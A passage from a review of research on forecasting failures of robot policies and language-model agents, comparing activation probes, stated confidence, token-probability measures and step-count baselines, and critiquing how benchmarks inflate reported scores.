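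These results weaken the case for internal access without ruling it out. A policy computes its actions from its activations, so a probe on the activations could in principle recover anything the actions reveal. But there were about 50 runs per task, and an activation vector has thousands of dimensions. Huang and colleagues argue that with so little data, a small probe learns what the training scenes look like, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. Some of ActProbe's results are consistent with overfitting to extra inputs. Adding the arm's position and speed lowered its AUROC on new tasks from 0.73 to 0.63 with OpenVLA, although it made no difference with another policy.

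ActProbe's score also depends on the task description. On tasks that involved opening doors and drawers, it scored 0.83 with the correct description and 0.49 with one from an unrelated category, while a version without a description scored 0.71. Every run of a task has the same description, so the description alone can't distinguish the runs that will fail. It may help the network identify which corrections are large for that task, or it may only indicate which tasks are hard.

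ActProbe's real-robot test was less successful. The researchers trained a monitor in simulation, then tested it on a humanoid robot's 12 attempts at each of two tasks. ActProbe classified six attempts correctly at one task and five at the other, compared with two and three for SAFE. But always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct for at least six of the 12 attempts at each task.

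Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe to stop failing runs early while a policy was training. The policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps. Part of this reduction came from starting a new run immediately after each success, which requires no forecast.

Internal access may be more useful for diagnosis. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and links these features to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. When the monitor raises an alarm, it lists the features that contributed most, which gives an operator some idea of what went wrong.

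### A strong probe with frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a much higher AUROC than SAFE or ActProbe. The researchers ran OpenVLA 100 times across five simulated tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at layer 16 of 32 to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure.

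The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on the last 15 steps before each failure. A signal based on action disagreement, which measures how much the actions vary across several slightly shifted copies of the image, scored 0.496, no better than chance.

SAFE's AUROC measures how well it identifies runs that will fail, whereas the 0.972 measures how well the probe identifies steps close to the failure in runs that all failed. Those steps come later than most of the steps they were compared with, so a step counter might also do well, but the study did not include one.

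The study's other results are weaker:

- The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, was only 0.352, partly because steps close to a failure are rare.
- When the researchers shifted the camera image around instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689. It had therefore learned more than how to recognise a black rectangle, but most of its advantage over chance was gone.
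- In runs with normal images, the probe started 3.32 separate warnings per run, even though warnings were active for less than 3% of steps. Some may have been justified, since 43% of normal runs failed. But the researchers had set the threshold on these same runs, so new runs could produce more warnings.

The probe's training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have learned to recognise particular scenes and how they usually unfold. The failure times are also uncertain, because automatic rules set them, for example when the arm made little progress for 25 steps, and nobody checked them by hand. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate these steps in hindsight, not that the probe would predict failures in new runs.

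### Watching the robot or watching the clock

In many robot benchmarks, successful runs stop early and failed ones continue to the time limit, so elapsed time can predict the outcome. A monitor can then do well just by raising an alarm in every run still going at, say, step 30.

*EgoOddball* measures how far this shortcut can go. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ the share of failed runs that have. A clock that raises its alarm after step $\tau$ leaves $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes alone and catches $1-F_F(\tau)$ of the failures. Its best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

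$$\max_\tau\ \tfrac12\bigl[1+F_S(\tau)-F_F(\tau)\bigr].$$

A failure predictor that uses only elapsed time can reach an AUROC of 0.975 if 95% of successes and no failures end by step 30. The researchers calculated this limit for 25 published sets of robot runs, including those from FIPER and SAFE, and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

A test with 816 new runs of a single policy confirmed the cause. A clock, which predicts failure from elapsed time alone, had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 when every run continued for the same number of steps and 0.965 when the same runs stopped at success.

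The researchers also applied FIPER's calibration procedure to a clock, a baseline whose only score is the number of elapsed steps. The last column of the table shows FIPER's results on a fairer test, in which every run is observed for the same number of steps. The researchers picked a step a quarter of the way to the maximum run length, kept only the runs still going at that point, and checked whether FIPER had raised an alarm by then. The clock gives all these runs the same score, so its result on this test is exactly 0.5.

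| Task | FIPER, full runs | Clock, full runs | FIPER at the quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

The clock matches or beats FIPER on four of the five tasks. At the quarter mark, FIPER is only slightly better than chance on sorting and stacking. On the T-shaped block task, it is not reliably above chance at any of the three points tested. The rope result comes from only 20 runs. The quarter mark is a demanding test because an alarm slightly later receives no credit. On sorting, FIPER's score rose to 0.634 at the halfway mark.

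This doesn't mean that FIPER itself works by waiting. With the T-shaped block, only about a fifth of its correct alarms came after the time by which 95% of successful calibration runs had ended. It did worse than the clock mainly because it raised false alarms on 56% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. FIPER also compares more favorably with the clock on a score that gives less credit for later alarms, and the clock never significantly outperformed it on that score.

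Monitors that add up a score over the whole run are more prone to the shortcut. Römer and colleagues had already found that such sums distinguish failed runs from successful ones mainly by length. *EgoOddball* found the same weakness in Sentinel, an earlier monitor that adds up changes of plan. On ten published sets of simulated runs, Sentinel's balanced accuracy at the quarter mark was between 0.49 and 0.63.

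SAFE's running sum has the same property, and Gu and colleagues recognised the problem. For the simulated tasks where runs stopped at success, they cut every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task. *EgoOddball* checked this remedy on one of SAFE's published sets and found that a clock had an AUROC of 1.00 on full runs and 0.59 on shortened runs. The remaining advantage comes from pooling tasks that differ in both the length of their shortest run and their failure rate.

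Pooling tasks also lets a predictor score well by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. On the same shortened runs, a predictor given only each task's failure rate in other runs reached an AUROC of 0.843. SAFE's two versions scored 0.90 and 0.93 on familiar tasks with this policy, so much of their performance could come from differences in task difficulty. The data splits differ, and *EgoOddball* did not rerun SAFE's trained monitors, so their within-task AUROC is unknown. On new tasks, which have no record of past failures, SAFE scored between 0.80 and 0.84 with the same policy, though a probe might still infer a task's difficulty from the scene.

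The last experiment in *EgoOddball* tests how much camera images improve a monitor that already uses the task, the elapsed time, and the robot's position and actions. The researchers fixed their monitors in advance and ran 1,248 new runs of equal length on two tasks. Adding a measure of image novelty raised AUROC by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), well below the 0.02 they had set as the smallest useful gain. This result covers one measure of novelty, not policy activations in general, but like ActProbe it suggests that simple signals from the robot's movements are a hard baseline to beat.

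### Whether an alarm comes in time to help

*EgoOddball* builds on results from *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,562 simulated runs from two vision-language-action models. All 262 failures were timeouts at step 220, so a simple count of the policy's decisions separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. The drop in AUROC mentioned earlier also comes from this study. A monitor that counts the decisions since the arm last made a clear movement scored 0.979 on full runs but 0.637 on only an early part of each.

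They also tested whether failing runs could still have succeeded from an earlier point, by restarting the simulator many times from saved points in each run. For one model, they examined 66 failures on a set of deliberately varied tasks. Only 14 had a saved point from which the policy, left to continue, had at least an even chance of success. The last such point typically came around step 44. In the other 52, the policy probably could not handle that version of the task from the start, so an alarm would have reflected a hard task rather than a run that went wrong partway.

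A simple scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object and pulls back, raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 33. With this script, the last chance to recover typically came around step 64. The movement-based monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, long after most of these chances had passed.

The researchers then calculated whether it would pay to stop and restart the robot after each alarm. If a share $p$ of runs fail, the highest affordable false alarm rate is

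$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{saving per failure}}{\text{cost per false alarm}} .$$

The formula assumes that the monitor catches every failure. For the same model, 13.7% of runs failed. The researchers counted a reset as equal to ten times the running time of a typical successful run. Stopping a failure at the first step saves 220 steps, worth 0.227 resets. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, together worth about 1.297 resets. The limit on the false alarm rate is then $0.159\times 0.227/1.297$, or 2.8%, where 0.159 is the ratio of failed to successful runs. The movement-based monitor missed some failures and caught the others late, so its limit was 1.0%. Its false alarm rate was 7.3%.

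A monitor modelled on SAFE ranked runs well, but its threshold did not carry over to new tasks, where it raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs instead of the intended 5%. Disagreement among sampled actions, tested on the other model, came closest to reducing costs, with false alarms on 2.3% of successful runs. But no monitor clearly reduced costs for either model at its normal strength. When the researchers weakened one of the models so that it failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

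These estimates assume that a failure wastes time and requires a reset, but does no other harm. If a failing robot could break a glass or injure someone, a higher false alarm rate would be acceptable, but the alarm would have to come before the damage. Researchers cannot use a dataset in which every failure is a timeout to test whether alarms come early enough.

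## Token probabilities and stated confidence during long language-agent runs

Token probabilities and stated confidence are the easiest signals to get from a language-model agent. In the robot experiments, token probabilities did little better than chance. Text agents write far more, including their reasoning about what to try next, so their signals could contain more information about a coming failure. But many published scores come from finished runs, so they measure failure detection rather than prediction.

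### Combining the steps of a run into one score

Let $u_t$ be the uncertainty at step $t$, such as the average token entropy or 100 minus the stated confidence. Oh and colleagues show how the common ways of combining these values into one score are related:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\;\ge\;\max_t u_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,u_t ,$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on $w_T$ gives the last step.

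Suppose a coding agent's uncertainty scores over five steps are 10, 60, 10, 10 and 10. The mean is 20, the maximum is 60 and the last score is 10. If the agent was unsure at step 2 how to read a bug report and then checked with the user, the last score is the right one for predicting failure. If it guessed and then treated the guess as fact, the maximum is the right one. The scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two runs.

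Multiplying the steps' chances of success ignores any dependence between them. If two steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as wrong if it increased the number of actions needed to reach the goal, as computed by the simulator's expert planner. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs will get that far without a wrong step. The actual figure was 62%, because wrong steps cluster in the same runs.

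Confident early errors are a bigger problem. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a wrong step, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, the models' stated confidence in their action averaged 86% and 84%, respectively. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later regained the lost progress, but only 10% of them succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps spent on recovery, since each run was limited to 50 steps. If uncertainty doesn't rise at the wrong step, a better way of combining uncertainty across steps won't produce a warning there.

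### Halfway through a run and at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how well these signals predict failure at each stage of a run. They gave five open-weight models, with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that take persistent searching to find; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. Each model attempted each of 646 questions eight times, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs of up to 80 tool calls each. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four measures from its token probabilities.

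On finished runs, the confidence stated at the last step distinguished failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark combinations. Averaging the stated confidence over all steps gave about 0.71, and perplexity at the last step gave about 0.67. Some token measures changed direction between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, failed runs tended to have higher average entropy than successful ones with Qwen3.5-27B (AUROC 0.69) but lower average entropy with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.33), so an alarm designed for the first model would tend to flag the wrong runs on the second.

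Li and colleagues tested whether the signals could predict failure partway through a run. They took runs of at least 11 steps and used only the first 10%, 20% and so on of each record. At 50%, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90%, none had reached 0.70. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence for each model. The research rows are averages over the three benchmarks, and the coding rows come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

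| Model and task type | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, research | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6, research | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, coding | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
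| Qwen3.5-122B, coding | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7, coding | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

On the research tasks, combining steps or signals hardly helped. The best way of combining steps, a running minimum, raised the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through a run from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

An alarm triggered by confidence below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of failures. But only 64% of its alarms would be correct, slightly more than the 62% of all runs that fail. Going by these averages, it would also go off in nearly nine out of ten successful runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold catches 76% of failures, and 88% of its alarms are correct. Li and colleagues use this late signal to decide when to retry a question.

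The halfway result is weak even though the test was generous. The AUROCs compare runs of different questions, so a signal can score well just by tracking question difficulty. Also, as Lin and colleagues point out, a live monitor can count steps but can't determine what fraction of the run is complete until it ends.

The wording of the confidence question may explain part of the late jump, but not all of it. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next tool call was to return useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues also tested two versions that asked about the final answer, using Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets. Both produced the same weak early scores and late rise.

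### Does path switching explain the weak early signal?

Li and colleagues propose that early confidence is uninformative because agents often abandon the approach they were confident or doubtful about. They call this path switching. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify someone who was a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), then combined the Nobel and ambassador clues (55%). An alarm for confidence below 60% would have gone off at this last search, even though it led the agent to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence then rose to 85%, 90% and 95%.

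The researchers identified switches in approach by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "try a different approach". At least one switch appeared in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between stated confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 during the five steps before the last switch. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

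Hard questions could cause both frequent switching and uninformative confidence, so Li and colleagues grouped the questions in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. The AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 for hard questions, 0.54 to 0.82 for medium ones and 0.57 to 0.77 for easy ones.

This evidence is correlational. Steps after the last switch also tend to come late in the run, when the agent has read more pages and may already have found the answer. Li and colleagues do not compare them with equally late steps in runs without a switch. A stronger test would be to prevent the agent from changing direction in a random half of runs and check whether its early confidence becomes more informative.

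The keyword search also found only 75.9% of the switches in 200 runs that the researchers annotated by hand, though nearly every switch it flagged was real. Some of the switches counted as the last one in a run must therefore have been followed by another. This would probably weaken the contrast between before and after the last switch, so it is unlikely to have created the result.

The comparison between benchmarks only partly supports this explanation. In Terminal-Bench, only 50% of runs contain a detected switch, and stated confidence is more informative halfway through, as predicted. Li and colleagues suggest that coding agents switch less because their commands change files, which makes it harder to start again. But Humanity's Last Exam has even fewer runs with a detected switch (36.9%), yet its early signals are also weak. Confidence on the coding tasks is also fairly informative after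 only 20% of the run, possibly because the agents recognise some tasks as hard.

Even if the explanation is right, it can't be used to raise an alarm during a run, because it isn't clear which switch is the last until the run ends.

The agent's log contains some early information about failure that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's risk scores had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. The monitor's scores may also reflect how hard the questions were, since hard questions probably lead to more failed searches.

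### Better scores, mostly from finished runs

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report a stronger signal from token probabilities. They tested two agents on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and automatic tests check the result. At each step, they computed 14 uncertainty measures, including perplexity, several kinds of entropy, and P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own output is correct. A classifier that used summaries of all 14 measures reached an AUROC of up to 0.73 with Gemma-4-31B and 0.71 with Qwen3.6-35B.

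Those summaries cover completed runs, so the result shows failure detection rather than forecasting. It is compatible with the weak halfway scores in *Last Step Matters*, because a summary of a whole run includes the last steps. Each agent also attempted each of the 258 tasks only once, so the AUROC doesn't show whether the signal picks out hard tasks or attempts that went wrong. *From Uncertainty to Action* mainly studied when correcting an agent improves the result, which turned out to be a different problem from detecting failure.

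Stated confidence was of little use on AppWorld because Gemma reported 100% confidence at 86% of its steps. Oh and colleagues also had weak results when they averaged signals over whole customer-service runs, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence and two token measures on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. In both studies the signal depended on the middle of the run as well as the end, unlike the last-step confidence that worked well on research questions.

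In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that the uncertainties of individual steps should be combined according to how the steps depend on one another. Their method, RUPA, turns a run into a graph whose nodes are the agent's steps, tool calls and results. Links connect the current step to earlier events, such as one it repeats or an error it responds to. Each agent step starts with an uncertainty based on token entropy, while each tool result starts with a score based on visible problems, such as an error message or an empty result.

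RUPA then passes uncertainty along the links. Leaving out a term for how closely a step relates to the original goal, the uncertainty that step $t$ inherits is a weighted average of the scores $P_i$ of the events linked to it:

$$G_t=\frac{\sum_i w_{it}P_i}{\sum_i w_{it}},\qquad w_{it}=\rho\,r\,\delta^{\,\text{age}-1}.$$

Here $r$ is the strength of the link, $\rho$ is a coefficient for the link's type, estimated from unlabelled runs, and $\delta=0.8$ reduces the weight of older events. Suppose an agent repeats a search from two steps earlier that had an uncertainty score of 0.9, and the step in between had a score of 0.1. With the default strengths of 0.95 for a repetition and 0.35 for the next step in sequence, and with $\rho=1$, the weights are 0.76 and 0.35. The inherited uncertainty is then 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. RUPA combines this with an average of earlier scores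 that gives recent ones more weight, then adds the current step's uncertainty.

On finished runs from three benchmarks, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of the six models tested, but it beat the best earlier method by only 0.01 to 0.05. With MiniMax-M2.7, for example, RUPA scored 0.718 and the best earlier method scored 0.694. The choice of model affected AUROC far more than the choice between these methods. Plain entropy scored 0.81 with Gemma-4-31B, while RUPA scored only 0.58 with GPT-oss-120B.

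The links seem to help, since the score for MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 0.718 to 0.681 when Ma and colleagues replaced them with random ones. But some of the uncertainty RUPA passes on comes from error messages and repeated actions, which an outside observer could also see. If an agent confidently misreads a bug report, RUPA has little uncertainty to pass on until something visibly goes wrong.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the methods could predict a run's outcome before it ended. Using MiniMax-M2.7 on two of the benchmarks, they cut each run off after a fixed percentage or number of steps and gave the methods only that first part. RUPA did better than the other methods, especially when little of the run was available. They present these results only as curves for a single model and don't report lead times, so the test is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how early they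 would raise an alarm.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with the step number as predictors of a run's outcome. At every step, their agents estimated the probability that the whole run would succeed, and the researchers scored all these estimates against the outcomes. On ALFWorld, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. The step number alone had AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.768, respectively.

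As in many robot benchmarks, failed ALFWorld runs often continue to the step limit, which gives the step counter its advantage in predicting failure. Pooling early and late steps probably also lowers the scores for stated confidence if agents stay confident late in failing runs.

The agents were overconfident late in their runs. Over the last ten steps allowed, Qwen's average forecast of success was 42 percentage points above the actual success rate, and Llama's was 83 points above it. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also overconfident late in their runs when they answered questions that usually took about three steps. The step counter was much less useful in those short runs. With Gemini it scored 0.495, and stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step counter did.

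Training can make stated confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, according to how close its confidence $c$ at each step was to the final outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{reward}=1-(c-Y)^2 .$$

If runs like the current one succeed 30% of the time, stating 30% earns the highest average reward. Hathidara trained and tested the model on recorded runs from three text environments, pooling all steps.

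| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Step number and output length alone predicted outcomes better than the trained confidence did in two of the three environments, but the last row shows that training added information beyond them. Training also reduced the model's average entropy to about a sixth of its former level. On TextWorld and WebShop, the AUROC of low entropy as a sign of success dropped to 0.40 and 0.43, so the model's token probabilities now indicated slightly more confidence in runs that failed.

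Hathidara also trained the model while it acted in ALFWorld and looked at only the first three steps of each run, when elapsed time is almost no help in predicting failure. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only the correct answer format. Most of this gain came from predicting, from the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. Predicting which attempts at the same task would fail remained much harder.

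## Hidden-state probes on recorded language-agent runs

Probes use the thousands of activations that a language model's token probabilities and stated confidence compress into a few numbers. Researchers have reported much higher scores for probes than for stated confidence, in some cases from the first step of a run. Interpreting these scores requires knowing which steps the researchers compared and how they labelled them.

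### Building a probe from recorded runs

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure. They recorded 800 runs of each of three small models in each of two text environments. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters). In TextCraft, the agent has to craft an item by following a chain of recipes. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

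The researchers recovered the activations by feeding the text of each run back through the model that had produced it. Activations depend only on the text so far, so the replay reproduces the original ones, apart from rounding. The researchers kept one layer's activations at the last token of each action. These can reflect all the text before that token, so they can carry information about the task, the earlier results and the action itself.

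They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each round of the interaction, using only the runs still going at that point. Let $h_i$ be the activations of run $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the run eventually failed and −1 if it succeeded. With $C=1$, the fit minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-z_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\bigr).$$

The sum is small when failures get high scores and successes get low ones. The first term keeps the weights $w$ small. Without it, the fit could separate the training runs perfectly without learning anything that applies to new runs, because each activation vector of the largest model has 3,584 entries and there are only 800 runs.

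Fitting round by round also removes the advantage of a step counter, because all the runs in a comparison have reached the same round.

The TextCraft data contain eight runs of each of 100 tasks. If runs of the same task were in both the training and test sets, a probe could memorise that task's failure rate. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the data by task, so that no probe scored a run of a task it had been trained on. This prevents memorisation, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as long recipes, and use that to predict failures on new tasks.

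### A signal in the first round

On TextCraft, the first-round probe had an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 with Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591, reached 0.896 by round 3 and later exceeded 0.92. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop was close to chance at first and became informative only after the second round.

Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a classifier that used five features visible from outside:

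- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action
- the same average over earlier rounds
- the number of tokens generated
- the length of the text so far
- the number of earlier replies from the environment that contained words such as "error" or "invalid".

This classifier was barely better than chance in round 1. It became informative around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs were already over. Adding its features to the probe did not increase the computation saved by stopping failing runs early.

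The five features leave out much of what an outside observer could see, including the task description. After one round of TextCraft, the agent has taken a single action, so most of the task-specific text it has processed is the task description. The AUROC of 0.86 may therefore largely reflect how hard the item is to craft. A classifier trained on the task descriptions would be a better baseline. For coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a difficulty model that reached 0.786 on unseen tasks from the problem statement alone. In their own tests, early probes were weak at separating failed from successful runs of the same task.

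Task difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the rise on WebShop. The request is the same in round 3 as in round 1, so most of the improvement probably comes from what happened in the run between those rounds, such as a search that returned no suitable products. A second model reading the log might notice the same thing. The experiment did not include such a model, so it does not show that a monitor needs access to the activations.

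The choice of layer may also have made the scores for Qwen3-1.7B slightly too high, because the researchers chose that layer as part of the main experiment. They chose the layer for Qwen-2.5-7B on separate pilot runs.

The signal also appeared in ALFWorld, the simulated household environment. On 477 runs of 120 tasks, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.815 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 with Qwen3-1.7B.

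### Near-perfect scores three steps before failure

In *Goal-Drift Probes*, linear probes predicted failures on ALFWorld three steps in advance with a much higher AUROC, 0.989 for a Qwen2.5-7B agent and 0.97 to 0.98 for a Llama-3-8B agent.

The meaning of "three steps in advance" depends on which step counts as the failure. If the failure is a timeout at step 50, the probe makes its prediction at step 47, long after most successful runs have finished. The agent's log is by then very long and probably full of fruitless searches. The forecast may be accurate, but three steps are unlikely to be enough to rescue the run. If the failure is the first action that abandons the goal, the same score would be evidence of a real early warning. Ruan and colleagues' lower score for the same model would fit the first reading, since they predicted the outcome from early rounds.

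The study does control for step number. It removes the linear relationship between each activation and the step, after which the AUROC is still at least 0.939 at every layer. In its usual form, this control fits a straight line to each activation $h_t$ and keeps what is left:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t-(a+b\,t).$$

This rules out a simple linear counter, but activations can still encode the step nonlinearly. Suppose one activation takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 over steps 1 to 5. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so subtracting it only shifts the activation by a constant. If the failing examples all come from step 5 and the successful ones from steps 2 to 4, this activation separates them perfectly. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only runs at the same step.

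Task identity is another possible shortcut, since the probes could also identify the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Task type alone is unlikely to explain the result. If ALFWorld's six broad task types were equally common and had failure rates of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, perfect knowledge of the task type would give an AUROC of only 0.83. The probe also averaged 0.99 on task types left out of its training. Task type could still help in combination with elapsed time, because 20 steps may be normal for moving two objects but a bad sign for moving one.

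Performance fell more when the researchers collected new runs. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two collections with different random seeds and 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. These scores are still high, but the drop from 0.989 suggests that the original score partly reflected features specific to that collection.

Another way to label steps is to test how promising each one really was. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, let a Llama-2-7B agent continue from step $t$ several times and averaged the final rewards of the $N$ continuations:

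$$r_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r^{(i)} .$$

They labelled a step as successful or failing if this average clearly fitted only one group, then trained a separate probe for each step and layer. This label suits forecasting better than the outcome of one run because it estimates the agent's chance of success from that step on.

On ALFWorld, the probes' accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. The test sets were probably very small, since every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test examples. With 20 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. The labelling rule also drops ambiguous steps, which would be the hardest for a monitor to classify. Accuracy was highest at step 2, before the agent had done much, which again suggests that the accuracy reflects the difficulty of the task.

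### Catching a bad tool call before it runs

Some probes predict errors in individual tool calls rather than the outcome of the whole run. A wrong call, such as a payment to the wrong account, can do damage at once, so a warning is useful even if it comes just before the call runs.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network on activations from the last layer of three models. The network uses the activations at the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket, so it runs after the model has written the call but before the system carries it out. They counted a call as bad if its tool name or arguments differed from those of a reference call. The test calls were mostly simple calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index.

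They compared the probe with resampling, which asks the model for the same call three times and checks whether the answers agree.

| Model | Bad calls caught, probe | Correct alarms, probe | Bad calls caught, resampling | Correct alarms, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 34% | 45% | 99% |

Healy and colleagues conclude that the probe has higher recall than resampling for all three models, but they compare the probe's average recall over good and bad calls with resampling's recall on bad calls alone. On bad calls, the probe does better only for Qwen, where two in three of its alarms are false. Its overall accuracy for Qwen was 74%, while labelling every call correct would have scored 83%. The comparison is also rough because the reported accuracies imply that, for two of the models, the two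 methods were tested on different shares of bad calls. The probe's main advantage is that it needs no extra calls to the model.

A missing tool call is harder to notice than a wrong one, because there is nothing to inspect. Tatsat and Shater (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026) trained probes to predict, from the activations before each step, whether the step required a tool. If the probe predicts that a tool is required and the agent doesn't call one, the monitor raises an alarm. Like the robot monitor described earlier, the probes used sparse autoencoder features so that an operator can see which features contributed to a warning.

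The alarm compares the need for a tool, as detected by the probe, with what the agent does. In a test with GPT-OSS 20B, the agent missed 343 required tool calls, about a third of the total, and the probe flagged roughly 258 of them (75%). In the main test, the probe recognised 74% of all steps that required a tool. The similar rates suggest that it detects the need for a tool about equally well whether or not the agent makes the call.

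False alarms are the main difficulty. The probe also indicated that a tool was needed at 23% of the steps that didn't need one. If that rate holds when the agent is right not to make a call, and the two tests had similar numbers of such steps, the probe would raise about 200 false alarms alongside the 258 correct alarms.

A second probe estimated the risk of the next tool call with 90.3% accuracy, but risky calls were so rare that always answering "low risk" would have scored 88.8%. The probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, a figure that is more useful to an operator than the overall accuracy.

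Tatsat and Shater found that probes on the raw activations predicted better than those on sparse features, so the explanations that sparse features provide come with some loss of accuracy. The features that contributed most to the tool-need probe included ones labelled as numbers and as legal or formal language. These reflect the subject of the request more than the agent's internal state, and could be misleading on other kinds of work.

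### Stable activations are not correct ones

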